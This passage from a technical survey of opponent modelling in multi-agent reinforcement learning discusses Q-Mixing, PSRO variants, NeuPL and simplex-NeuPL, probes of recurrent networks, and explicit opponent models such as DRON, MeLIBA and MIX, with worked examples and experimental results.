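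### The ten-round prisoner's dilemma again

In the previous section's example, the opponent either always cooperates, with probability p, or plays tit for tat. The exact action values before the first move are as follows.

| First move | Against the cooperator | Against tit for tat | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 48 | 32 | 32 + 16p |
| Defect | 50 | 31 | 31 + 19p |

Q-Mixing therefore defects only if p is above 1/3, whereas the optimal policy already does so above 1/17.

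At p = 0.2 the averages are 35.2 for cooperating and 34.8 for defecting, while the true values, with optimal play afterwards, are 34.0 and 34.4. Q-Mixing overvalues cooperation by 1.2 points and defection by only 0.4, because its average for cooperation includes the payoff from exploiting a cooperator from round 2, although cooperating in round 1 doesn't reveal whether the opponent is one. In round 2 the posterior is still 0.2 and the averages again favour cooperation. The learner therefore puts off defecting, which would test the opponent, until the last round, and scores 32 points, compared with an optimum of 34.4. Updating the weights during play doesn't help, because cooperating produces no evidence that would change them.

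Q-Mixing happens to play optimally above 1/3 in this example, so it does better between 1/3 and 1/2 than a learner that acts on the most likely identity. Its loss is greatest just below 1/3, at about 4.7 points. This loss grows with the length of the match, reaching almost 65 points at 100 rounds. Q-Mixing's threshold is 1/3 for any match of three rounds or more, while the optimal threshold falls towards zero as matches get longer.

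Looking ahead reduces the problem. Suppose the learner works through every sequence of its next k moves and the possible replies, updates the posterior exactly along the way, and uses averaged values only at the end of each sequence. The threshold is then 1/(2k + 1), which is still 1/3 with one step of lookahead. The learner has to look three rounds ahead to probe at p = 0.2, and eight to reach the optimal threshold of 1/17. In a robot-navigation problem with 20 rooms, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* found that even one step of lookahead tended to improve performance, though it made decisions slower.

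### Correcting the values

Smith, Anthony, Wang and Wellman also give a corrected method, Q-Mixing with value iteration, which starts from the averaged values and repeatedly recomputes the value of each action. Each new value is the expected immediate reward under the current weights plus the expected value of the next observation, calculated with the weights the learner will hold at that point.

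If each observation includes the full history, this calculation is the recursion from the previous section and yields a Bayes-optimal policy. If an observation contains only the current position, the weights cannot reflect anything the opponent did earlier. The calculation then solves a different game, in which the opponent redraws its policy at every step with probabilities that depend on the position.

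The correction requires a model of the game's dynamics under every opponent, and each iteration has to go through all observations and actions. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* says this may be infeasible in practice. In a small soccer game with five opponents, the method reached an optimal policy in 14 iterations. That policy was a best response to each opponent as well as to their mixture, so the learner had no reason to probe. The experiment confirms that the calculation works, but it doesn't show whether the correction would make a learner probe when it should.

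Another possible remedy is to reward information directly. HORIZON receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the map's hidden parameters and scoring tiles. Without the bonus, its match win rate fell from 72% to 66%, and the improvement in its win rate between the first and fifth matches fell from 16 percentage points to 8. However, the bonus does not reward learning the opponent's type. A bonus of this kind can also lead a learner to give up more reward to get information than it gains by using that information. The exact recursion avoids this problem.

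### Training the classifier

Training the classifier in step 2 requires no extra simulation because it reuses the observations saved while training each specialist. Each observation is labelled with the opponent that the specialist was facing, and a network learns to predict the label. In the original version, the network's only input is the current observation.

The classifier's output reflects the proportions of the opponents in its training data. Smith, Anthony and Wellman correct for this when the mixture in the match is different. If σ̄ is the mixture in the training data and ψ(k | h) is the classifier's output, the corrected weight is proportional to

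ψ(k | h) σ(k) / σ̄(k).

Suppose a classifier trained on equal amounts of data from three opponents gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the match mixture is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the corrected weights are about 0.35, 0.18 and 0.47, and the third opponent becomes the most likely.

Smith and colleagues use the whole history by multiplying the outputs for successive observations. With balanced training data, this would be correct if the observations were independent given the opponent. But consecutive observations in a grid game are often nearly identical, so multiplying can count the same evidence many times and put far too much weight on one opponent.

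The labels can also mislead the classifier, because every stored observation of μₖ comes from a match played by the specialist for μₖ. The classifier can therefore learn to recognise the specialist's habits instead of the opponent's. In Running With Scissors, one of the test games, players collect rock, paper and scissors items and then play one round with what they hold. The learner's observation includes its own inventory. A specialist against a rock collector should gather paper, so the classifier may treat paper in the learner's own inventory as evidence of a rock collector, even though Bayes' rule gives the learner's own choices no weight.

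### Experiments with an equal training budget

The soccer experiment also compared Q-Mixing with ordinary training. Ordinary training used one network, trained against the uniform mixture of the five opponents. Q-Mixing split the same total amount of simulation equally among five networks, each trained against one opponent. Smith, Anthony, Wang and Wellman tested both methods on 860 mixtures, with weights in steps of 0.1, for 30 episodes each. Both methods won against almost every mixture. Q-Mixing did slightly better across the range of mixtures, with slightly higher variance, and the researchers describe the improvement as incremental. A larger improvement was unlikely because a single policy can be a best response to all five opponents in this game.

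They also used Gathering, in which two players harvest apples that grow back faster when more apples are nearby. Each player sees only a window in front of it and can temporarily remove the other with a beam. The population had three opponents, and Q-Mixing with fixed weights scored higher against their uniform mixture than a network trained directly on that mixture.

The proposed explanation is that specialists learn stronger play. Against one of the three opponents, the specialist trained against it earned 227.93 ± 21.01, while the mixture-trained network earned 207.98 ± 15.92. These are 95% confidence intervals from five training runs, and they overlap considerably, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. All five runs also used the same three opponents, so the intervals don't measure how the result would vary with a different population.

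Adding the classifier raised the average return across the mixtures in Gathering but made it much more variable. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* attributes the variance to misidentifying opponents, which leads to poor actions throughout an episode. Smith, Anthony and Wellman later revised this explanation after finding a similar pattern in Running With Scissors. When they divided each return by the specialist's return against the same opponent, the extra variance disappeared. Their new explanation is that some opponents can be exploited for much more than others, so a learner that exploits each of them well has more variable returns. They tested this only in Running With Scissors, so misidentification may still have contributed to the variance in Gathering.

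Q-Mixing also had a clearer advantage in Running With Scissors. With fixed weights, it outperformed the mixture-trained network on every mixture tested. It sometimes outperformed even the specialists, which would be impossible if they were true best responses. Part of its advantage over the mixture-trained network may therefore come from limitations of the learning algorithm rather than the difficulty of facing a mixture.

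Averaging several networks can improve play simply by cancelling their errors. To test whether this explains the benefit of Q-Mixing, Smith and colleagues averaged networks that had each trained independently without specialising in one opponent. Adding more networks produced no consistent trend, and pairing two of them improved the return in only 12 of 25 combinations, so the benefit probably comes from specialisation.

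### Use inside PSRO

In PSRO, the opponent mixture often includes policies from earlier iterations, so training each new best response repeats some earlier training. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) introduces Mixed-Oracles, an algorithm that avoids this repetition. Each player trains only against the other side's newest policy and stores the resulting action values. Q-Mixing then combines all the stored values into a response to the current mixture, using the mixture's probabilities as fixed weights.

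On a small Gathering map, Mixed-Oracles converged in about half as many iterations as PSRO and used a quarter as much simulation. Its solution had about 30% less regret, measured by how much the players could gain by switching to any policy found during the run or in a separate test set. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, Mixed-Oracles found a solution comparable to PSRO's with far less training.

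Some of this saving came from how the training settings were chosen. The researchers had tuned them separately for single opponents and for mixtures, which led to much shorter training against single opponents: 1 million steps instead of 2.2 million on the Gathering map, and 3,000 instead of 100,000 in Leduc poker. But when they repeated the Gathering experiment with the same settings for every method, Mixed-Oracles still found solutions at least as good as PSRO's in fewer steps.

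Their other algorithm, Mixed-Opponents, averages the opponent's action values instead of the learner's, which creates a single new opponent for the learner to train against. In their rock-paper-scissors example, a win counts 1 and a draw ½. The learner has two policies, one that plays paper 30% of the time and scissors 70%, and one that plays rock 40% and paper 60%. The opponent has learned to answer the first with rock and the second with paper, and in the equilibrium among these policies it plays rock 52% of the time and paper 48%. PSRO trains against that mixture and adds paper to the learner's population, but the learner still cannot combine its policies into the equilibrium of the full game.

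The opponent's values for rock, paper and scissors are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.65 against the learner's paper-and-scissors policy, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 against the learner's other policy. Their averages, with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, are about 0.46, 0.41 and 0.63. The new opponent therefore plays scissors, which does well against both policies though it is the best response to neither. The learner responds by adding rock and can then mix its three policies into the full equilibrium.

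A response to this new opponent need not be a best response to the original mixture, so Mixed-Opponents gives up that objective to find more useful additions to the population. In a Gathering game, it had 50% less regret than PSRO after 25 iterations and continued to improve after PSRO had stopped. Unlike Mixed-Oracles, it also works with more than two players. In a three-player version of Gathering, it found a solution about as good as PSRO's in half the time.

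### Compressing the specialists into one network

Q-Mixing has to store and run one network for every opponent with positive weight, and in PSRO the number of networks can grow with each iteration. Smith, Anthony, Wang and Wellman reduce the storage and computation with policy distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger system. They convert the averaged action values into probabilities, with higher probabilities for better actions, and train a network the size of one specialist to reproduce them. The training data are the observations already stored for the specialists, so distillation requires no new simulation.

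In Gathering, the compressed network matched the performance of Q-Mixing with fixed weights but had slightly higher variance. The network doesn't take the mixture as an input, so it plays according to the weights used during distillation. If the mixture changes, training a new network requires the specialists again.

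## Training one policy for every mixture

The compressed network at the end of the previous section works for one fixed set of mixture weights. To cover other mixtures, a trainer can give the network the weights σ as an input, so that the policy becomes π(a | h, σ). In each training episode, the trainer picks a mixture σ, draws an opponent from it, and gives the network σ but not the opponent's identity. Training raises the network's average return over these mixtures, and a network that can behave differently for each σ gets the highest average by playing a best response to each one.

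There are infinitely many mixtures, but a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the best response. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for each value of p, at least one of three plans is a best response. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, in finite games, if a mixture has only one best response, that policy is also the only best response to every mixture close enough to it. What the network learns about one mixture therefore usually applies to similar ones.

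### The population as the corners of a simplex

A mixture of two opponents is a point on a line segment with one opponent at each end. A mixture of three is a point in a triangle with one opponent at each corner, and the general shape for any number of opponents is called a simplex. Each iteration of PSRO picks one point in the simplex, trains a response to that mixture alone, and adds the response as a new corner. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu and colleagues instead train a single network to respond to every mixture in the simplex, a method they call simplex-NeuPL.

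It extends neural population learning (NeuPL), which Liu, Marris and colleagues introduced in *NeuPL* (2022). NeuPL stores the whole population in one network. Each policy is the network's behaviour for a particular input mixture, so the network plays both sides of every game. The population starts from a fixed policy, such as random play. The first mixture, σ₁, puts all its weight on this policy, and the network learns to beat that policy when given σ₁ as input. The next mixture, σ₂, is the equilibrium between the starting policy and this new one, and the list continues as in PSRO. Unlike PSRO, which finishes training one policy before it starts the next, NeuPL trains them all at once, so a weak policy can go on improving after others have begun to train against it.

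Simplex-NeuPL repeats the following steps:

1. With probability ε, draw a mixture at random from the whole simplex. Otherwise, pick one of the equilibrium mixtures σ₁, σ₂, and so on.
2. Draw an opponent from that mixture and play an episode.
3. Update the network to raise the learner's return.
4. At regular intervals, re-estimate the payoffs between the policies and recompute the equilibrium mixtures.

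Step 1 draws a list of weights from a Dirichlet distribution. When all the distribution's parameters are set to 1, every list is equally likely.

The population grows in step 4 if the newest policy has some weight in the equilibrium. The next mixture on the list is then new, and the network starts learning a response to it. Otherwise, the next mixture repeats the last one and adds no new policy. In NeuPL's experiments with Running With Scissors, the population levelled off at 12 distinct policies even when the limit was higher. In Simplex-NeuPL's experiments, the limit was eight.

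Sharing one network also makes strong opponents easier to beat. Liu and colleagues trained new agents against fixed equilibrium mixtures from a NeuPL population. Agents with random initial weights learned to beat a mixture of the first two policies, but not mixtures of the first four or seven. Agents that started with the trained network's perception and memory components learned to beat all three.

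### Combining the weights with the history

In both methods, the network first processes its observations and updates its memory, and only the final layers, which choose the action, receive σ. Liu and colleagues chose this design so that all the policies could share general skills such as movement. It also suits Bayes' rule, which can be written as

βₕ(k) ∝ σ(k) Lₖ(h),

where Lₖ(h) is the probability of the learner's observations if the opponent is μₖ, given the learner's own actions. This factor doesn't depend on σ. The memory can therefore collect evidence in the same way for every mixture, and the final layers can combine it with the prior. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, two rocks raised the first opponent's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. With a prior of 0.1, the same evidence raises it only to about 0.31.

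During training, a second network guides the policy by estimating the value of each action. This value network receives the opponent's identity from the simulator, but the policy does not. Unlike the values in Q-Mixing, its estimates are for a learner that keeps following this policy, without being told the opponent's identity. If the estimates are accurate, averaging them over the posterior on opponents gives each action's true value under the policy against the mixture. The value of an action that reveals the opponent includes the benefit of that information, to the extent that the policy has learned to use it.

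### Goofspiel

Goofspiel is a bidding game. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, each player holds bid cards numbered 1 to 5, and the players compete for point cards worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order. The higher bid wins the point card. Players learn who won each card but don't see each other's bids.

The population began with a policy that bids at random. The network learned to beat it by matching each bid to the value of the point card. The next policy beat this one by bidding 1 for the five-point card and outbidding its opponent by one on every other card, which wins the game 10 points to 5.

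The game is small enough to compute an exact best response to any mixture. Liu and colleagues did this by first using Kuhn's theorem to merge the mixture into a single equivalent opponent. They then compared several policies on randomly drawn mixtures, ranging from those with nearly all the weight on one opponent to nearly uniform ones. When the network received the true mixture, its return approached that of the exact best response. When it received equal weights instead, its return was much lower, though the gap narrowed as the true mixture became more even.

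The concentrated mixtures are the harder test. Their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was as low as 0.46, compared with 2.08 for equal weights on eight policies. Mixtures drawn uniformly from the simplex have an average entropy of about 1.72, so the network had rarely seen such concentrated ones among its random draws.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the network tracked its opponent's identity by training a small readout network to predict that identity from the prior and the output of the main network's memory module. They blocked the readout's training signal from reaching the main network, so this training could not change how the policy played. They compared the readout's predictions with the exact posterior, which they calculated by summing over every sequence of hidden bids that fitted the results so far. The readout reproduced the prior before the first bid and then followed the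 exact posterior closely. With equal weights as input, it started from a worse estimate but quickly caught up as evidence arrived.

This shows that the main network preserved the evidence about the opponent's identity, but not that the policy used all of it. In goofspiel the network has no recurrent memory, because each observation contains the learner's full history. A flexible readout might extract much of the posterior from any representation that keeps this history, even an untrained one. The near-optimal returns are better evidence that the policy used the information needed to play well.

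### Running With Scissors

In Running With Scissors, the network receives only a 4 × 4 patch of the map, so it needs a recurrent memory to infer the opponent's plan from indirect signs, such as rocks that have disappeared or an opponent that runs past scissors without taking them. The population's early policies each collected one type of item. A later policy observed its opponent before choosing a counter, and another learned to deceive that policy.

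Liu and colleagues tested two ways to play without knowing the opponent mixture. The first draws a policy from the population's equilibrium mixture and keeps it for the whole episode. This cannot lose on average to any mixture of the same population, and it earned a positive return. The second starts the network with a prior that weights every policy in the population equally and lets it adapt, which earned a far higher return.

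Part of this result follows from the design of the test. The random mixtures favoured no opponent, so they average to equal weights, and the return of a fixed policy is linear in the weights. An exact best response to equal weights would therefore have the highest average return in this test among all policies that aren't told the mixture. The experiment shows that the trained network came close enough to a best response to win by a wide margin. A high average doesn't give the adaptive policy the equilibrium's guarantee against each individual opponent.

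In goofspiel, the same two options earned similar returns. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because every bid in goofspiel directly affects the result, whereas players in Running With Scissors can watch each other before committing to a strategy. A goofspiel player makes the first bid knowing nothing about the opponent and has no choice about the last one. The player can use what they have learned in only three bids, and by then they may have already played some of the cards needed for the best response.

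### The share of sampled mixtures

The parameter ε sets how much of the training goes to random mixtures. To test its effect, Liu and colleagues trained networks with different values of ε in Running With Scissors, doing three runs for each value. They gave each network a uniform prior and measured its return against eight opponents from a separately trained population.

With ε = 0, which is ordinary NeuPL, the network did worse. It had trained on only a handful of equilibrium mixtures and had to generalise from them to equal weights. It also did much worse with ε = 1, when it trained only on random mixtures. Liu and colleagues suggest that it then trains too little on the responses that build the population. Random mixtures are a poor substitute for the equilibrium ones, which may put all their weight on a single policy. With eight opponents, a uniformly drawn mixture gives one opponent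 more than half the weight in only one draw in 16, and more than 90% of it in fewer than one in a million. The opponents also get weaker, because they are the same network conditioned on the equilibrium mixtures, and it no longer trains on those.

When both sides played their equilibrium mixtures, populations trained with some random sampling could also do better against the separate population than those trained without it.

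Liu and colleagues also tested the readout on opponents from the separate population. They measured how much each opponent's behaviour differed from that of each member of the network's own population, and weighted these differences by the readout's probabilities. The weighted difference fell early in the episode, so the readout was shifting towards familiar policies that resembled the new opponent. The readout became less reliable in the few long episodes. This is a fairly mild test of novelty, since both populations came from the same algorithm and starting policy, and both included policies that collected only rock, only paper or only scissors.

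### What rewards teach about the opponent

The policy in simplex-NeuPL learns to infer its opponent's identity only because doing so raises its return. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that a learner sometimes has to remember such distinctions to perform well. Suppose a learner must bet for or against an event that has a probability of 80% after one history and 20% after another. If its memory is in the same state after both, it must bet the same way, and it wins half its bets on average instead of 80%. A learner with low enough average regret must therefore distinguish the two histories in its memory. The same holds for hidden conditions, such as the opponent's identity, when they require opposite bets. *General agents contain world models* (2025) had proved a related result, that agents that pursue many goals must have policies that contain a predictive model of the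 environment.

The argument covers only distinctions that affect the learner's choices. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best plan is the same for p = 0.1 and p = 0.4, so a network can play optimally without representing the difference. Nayebi also proves that two environments can have different underlying probabilities even if the same choice is optimal in both on every bet. Optimal play therefore doesn't guarantee that a network contains an accurate posterior.

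A network also learns only from the situations that its own play produces. In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.2, cooperating until the last round earns 32 points, and probing earns more. But if a cooperating network adds a defection in round 1 before it has learned to react to the reply, its average falls to 31.6. Training can therefore discourage the probe before the network has learned how to use it. Training on many mixtures may help, because above p = 1/3 an early defection raises the average score even without a reaction. The network can learn the reaction there and apply it at lower values of p.

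Experiments with other recurrent networks support the link between what a network remembers and what is useful for control. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) trained networks to estimate action values in single-agent navigation tasks. As training progressed, the networks' memory held more information about the posterior over variables that mattered for control, and less about the posterior over irrelevant ones.

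Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found a similar pattern in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Their agent worked with partners who differed in how fast they did each of two tasks, and it could choose which task the partner did. It had no separate training objective for modelling partners. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the network's memory, recovered the partner's speeds more accurately as an episode went on. The probe was much less accurate for an agent that could not assign tasks. However, assigning tasks may also have let the agent see more of what its partner could do, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of having a use for this information from the effect of having more of it.

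The probe was also more accurate for an agent trained with only one partner, which had never needed to tell partners apart, than for the agent that couldn't assign tasks. Some information about a partner evidently enters the memory just because the partner affects what the agent observes, so a successful probe is weak evidence of a learned opponent model. The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence. In a version where the agent could not see its partner, training with varied partners led to 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 after training with a single partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

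Results are mixed on whether networks encode an opponent's hidden cards. *IRumAI* (2026) applied a linear probe to a network that plays Indian rummy. The probe's 13 most likely cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, about ten percentage points more than card counting. But in a different card game, *SkyNet* (2026) found no linear trace of the total value of the opponent's hidden cards in the baseline network. A modest trace appeared when the network was also trained to make auxiliary predictions. The games and networks differ, so the two results don't settle how often training on rewards alone is enough for a network to encode hidden cards.

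### More players and shared interests

NeuPL and simplex-NeuPL were designed for two players with opposite interests and identical roles. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) extends them to any number of players, who may have different roles and partly shared interests. Its method, NeuPL-JPSRO, aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends a strategy to each player and no player can gain by deciding, before seeing the recommendation, to ignore it.

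The paper also identifies a gap in NeuPL's convergence argument. Suppose one player announces a direction and the other earns a reward for choosing a different one. If the announcer always says "left", the other player learns how to respond to "left" but gets no training on other announcements. Its responses to those can drift as the shared network continues to learn, so a policy later trained against it faces an opponent that keeps changing. NeuPL-JPSRO therefore trains each new response against a frozen copy of the population, then trains the shared network to imitate the new policy while keeping the old ones unchanged. This restores the convergence guarantee if the imitation is exact, but earlier policies no longer keep improving as they do in NeuPL.

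With more players, the mixture is harder to give to the network as an input. If three other players have eight policies each, there are 512 combinations. NeuPL-JPSRO represents each policy by a learned list of numbers and gives the network a weighted summary of the most likely combinations. The table of payoffs still grows exponentially with the number of players, and the method doesn't control which equilibrium it reaches.

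Liu and colleagues tested adaptation in a task where two players control the front and rear legs of a simulated cheetah and earn a shared reward for running forward. With equal weights as its prior, the rear-leg player first tested its partner, then took control of the whole body if the partner was uncooperative or ran together with the partner if it was competent. The evidence for this is a video, which is weaker than the measured returns in Running With Scissors.

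### Choosing what to add to the population

Zhang and colleagues use a network conditioned on mixtures for a different purpose, to choose which policies to add to the population. Their algorithm, Global PSRO, also draws mixtures uniformly from the simplex and trains one network to respond to them. It treats each response as a candidate and estimates how exploitable the population's best mixture would be with that candidate included. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimated exploitability, along with the opponent trained to exploit the resulting mixture.

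They compared the methods in goofspiel with 13 cards, using the same number of simulated steps for each. The table gives the estimated exploitability of the population's least exploitable mixture, averaged over four runs.

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL, best variant | 0.244 | 0.132 |
| PSRO with equilibrium mixtures | 0.579 | 0.193 |

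NeuPL was ahead early on, but Global PSRO ended with about a third of NeuPL's exploitability. In smaller games, performance dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues picked candidates at random, so most of the gain seems to come from the selection step. The comparison didn't include simplex-NeuPL, and it measured how well each method held up against the most damaging opponent, not the return of an adaptive policy against a known mixture.

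## Explicit opponent models and when they help

The networks in the previous section learned about their opponents only because this raised their return. This is implicit modelling, in which a network with memory learns from rewards alone. An explicit opponent model is a component with its own prediction task, and its output goes into the learner's policy or value function. The classifier in Q-Mixing, for example, predicts the opponent's identity.

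An opponent model computed from the learner's history adds no information to that history. With unlimited training, a large enough recurrent policy network could therefore do without a separate model. But having one may make the policy much easier to learn. In the theoretical results on hidden identities, revealing the opponent's identity to the learner after each training episode removed the exponential growth in the number of episodes it needed.

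### What a model can predict

The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) lists models of an opponent's subgoals, reward function and policy, among others. Most of the designs discussed here estimate the opponent's next action, a compact summary of its policy, or its goal.

A prediction of the next action can enter the value function as an average. If the model gives the opponent's action b the probability μ̂(b | h), the learner can value its own action a at

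Q(h, a) = Σ_b μ̂(b | h) Q(h, a, b),

where Q(h, a, b) is the value of the two actions together. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, average the policy instead. Their learner works out how it would act against each possible opponent action and weights these responses by the predicted probabilities. With several opponents, the sum runs over every combination of their actions. Three opponents with six actions each have 216 combinations, so Sun and colleagues use a sample of 80.

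As the ten-round prisoner's dilemma showed, a learner can predict every next action correctly and still not know which opponent it faces.

An encoder network can summarise the opponent's whole policy by compressing the history into a short list of numbers z, called an embedding. A decoder network is trained to predict the opponent's behaviour from z. The learner's policy takes z as an input alongside the current observation. LIAM, the system in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains its decoder to reconstruct the other player's current observation and action, which a simulator can supply. After training, the encoder needs only the learner's own observations and actions.

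In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) predict the other player's goal. Their policy network takes the game state, the learner's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. To update the estimate, the learner runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the goal until the action it just observed becomes likely. They tested this in a game where two players collect coins of three colours. Each player knows only its own assigned colour, and both lose points for coins of the colour assigned to neither. The method outscored a recurrent policy with no opponent model and two versions that predicted the other player's next action. The game suits the method because both players learn the same task and there are only three possible goals. If an opponent pursued its goal differently from the learner,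 that goal would be harder to infer.

### The deep reinforcement opponent network

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential early design, the deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON). It processes the game state in one network and statistics about the opponent in another. In a small soccer game, these statistics include how often the opponent has made each kind of move, its latest action, and how often the learner has lost the ball to it.

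One version, DRON-concat, joins the two networks' outputs and computes action values from the result. The other, DRON-MoE, is a mixture of experts. Several expert networks each estimate action values from the state, and the opponent statistics determine their weights:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

DRON-MoE resembles Q-Mixing, but no expert belongs to a particular opponent, and one loss trains the experts and the weights together. The loss is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. The value at s′ uses the weights the learner will have by then, so DRON-MoE, unlike Q-Mixing, doesn't assume that the learner will know its opponent's identity after the next move.

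The opponent model so far is implicit, because it learns only from the game's rewards. He et al. then also trained it to predict either the opponent's action or its type. In the soccer game, the opponent picks an attacking or a defensive mode at random for each match. In quiz bowl, the learner plays against the recorded behaviour of human players and decides when to interrupt a question with an answer. The table gives average rewards.

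| Design | Soccer: rewards only | Soccer: with actions | Soccer: with types | Quiz bowl: rewards only | Quiz bowl: with actions | Quiz bowl: with types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRON-concat | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.672 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Ordinary Q-network | 0.616 | – | – | 0.95 | – | – |

The extra target helped DRON-concat, especially in quiz bowl, but not DRON-MoE. He and colleagues suggest that DRON-MoE's experts had already divided the opponents in a way that suited the action values, and that the labels may not match this division. They conclude that explicit modelling brings limited improvement, but expect it to suit games with hidden information, where it is clearer what the learner needs to predict.

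Both versions of DRON beat the ordinary Q-network even without the extra target. Against quiz players who usually answer in the last quarter of the question, the ordinary network lost 1.01 points on average, while DRON-MoE gained 0.56. But DRON also received the opponent's record, including average answering time and error rate. The comparison therefore shows that this record is valuable, but gives less evidence about the best way to process it.

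### A belief with a mean and a variance

DRON needs a person to choose the opponent statistics. MeLIBA, a system by Zintgraf and colleagues, replaces these statistics with an encoder that reads the whole history and outputs an approximate posterior over an embedding of the opponent, with a mean and a variance for each number. The embedding has a permanent part, for what stays fixed during the episode, and a temporary part, for what changes as the opponent reacts.

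A decoder predicts the opponent's later actions from the embedding. Training maximises, at each step t,

E[log p(later actions | z)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁),

where the expectation is over embeddings z drawn from the current belief qₜ. The logarithm is higher when the decoder gives more probability to what the opponent went on to do. KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions, so the second term penalises large changes from the previous belief. The encoder therefore has an incentive to change its belief only when the evidence improves its predictions.

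The policy receives the game state and all the means and variances, so it can respond to uncertainty about the opponent as well as to the most likely opponent. Rewards train the policy but not the encoder. The recorded actions are the only targets, so nobody has to label the opponents or list them in advance.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA in 13 rounds of chicken, in which a player who goes straight while the other swerves earns 8 points. The learner faces one of three types of opponent, which swerves after the learner has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on its type. The best plan is to swerve until the opponent does too, which reveals its type, and then to swerve only as often as that type requires. MeLIBA learned this plan, but so did RL², a recurrent network that learned from rewards alone. A version of MeLIBA with only the permanent part failed because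 it couldn't represent an opponent that counts the learner's swerves.

The explicit model, MeLIBA, did better in a cooperative treasure hunt, scoring 10.1 against 7.7 for RL², averaged over three runs. Two players carry coloured coins to matching banks, and the learner should leave its partner's preferred colour alone. Zintgraf and colleagues had expected an explicit model to help where rewards give only indirect evidence of the other player's strategy. Two simpler explicit models also scored about 10. One of them, LIOM, gives the policy a single random draw from the belief instead of its mean and variance, so knowing the degree of uncertainty made no measurable difference in this game.

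### Choosing the target to suit the game

All of these explicit models use a target chosen before training. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single target captures an opponent's intent in every game. A rock-paper-scissors player needs to predict the opponent's next action, whereas a chess player also has to anticipate positions many moves ahead.

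Their system, MIX, trains four recurrent encoders side by side, each with its own decoder and loss. The targets are:

- the opponent's next action;
- the opponent's current observation;
- the state of the game several steps later;
- the learner's own total reward over a fixed number of future steps.

The reward target captures only the opponent's effect on the learner, and it requires no data from the opponent. Its contrastive loss trains the encoder to match each moment with the reward that followed it rather than with rewards from other moments. A gating network then combines the four embeddings, using weights that can differ between features. It trains together with the policy, so it can give more weight to whichever predictions raise the return.

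Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM, MeLIBA, a feed-forward policy with no opponent model, and OMG, a 2024 method that predicts a future state. They used four games:

- Kuhn poker, a three-card game, with 33 to 50 hands per episode;
- predator-prey, where the learner is the prey and sees only nearby predators. It earns a point for touching exactly one predator and loses a point for touching several;
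- foraging, where two players compete for food but must cooperate to collect some of it;
- football, where the learner tries to score against six opponents.

Against opponents from training, MIX and LIAM did best in poker, and MIX did best in predator-prey, foraging and football. Only OMG matched MIX in foraging, and only in the versions with less varied opponents. In predator-prey without added diversity, OMG did worse than the policy with no opponent model, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of reconstructing the whole game state from a partial view. The gaps between methods generally widened as the opponents became more diverse.

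Every method did worse against unseen opponents, and the results were noisier, but the methods ranked similarly. MIX generally matched or beat the others, and OMG was slightly ahead in the least diverse foraging games. The football experiments included no unseen opponents. In poker, the test set contained one new opponent from each of six regions of the strategy space. The same counter-strategy wins throughout a region, so a learner could do well against these opponents with responses it had already learned.

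Testing the four targets one at a time supports the central claim more directly. Predicting future rewards worked best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in poker. In poker, the best target was the opponent's observation, which includes its card. Predicting actions was generally weak but competitive in football. Every target did badly in at least one game. MIX equalled or beat the best single target in three games and was slightly behind it in poker.

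Combining the targets added relatively little training time. In predator-prey, MIX took 4.3 hours to train, compared with 3.2 for the policy with no opponent model and 25.6 for MeLIBA. Its advantage also seems to come from keeping the predictions separate, since a single recurrent encoder of the same total size, trained on all four targets, did worse in both foraging and football.

These experiments don't settle whether an explicit opponent model is better than an implicit one, because they don't include a recurrent policy trained on rewards alone, like RL² in the treasure hunt. The policy with no opponent model also has no memory, so it can't use past play to identify its opponent. MIX's results show which predictions are useful in which game, but part of its lead over the memoryless policy may come from having memory.

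### Competing for food in fog

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, study when an opponent model helps. Two players compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid with walls, and each sees only the cells within two or five steps of itself. One map has five pieces of food close together, and the other has seven spread out behind walls. The layouts are symmetric, so the value of the game to each player is half the food.

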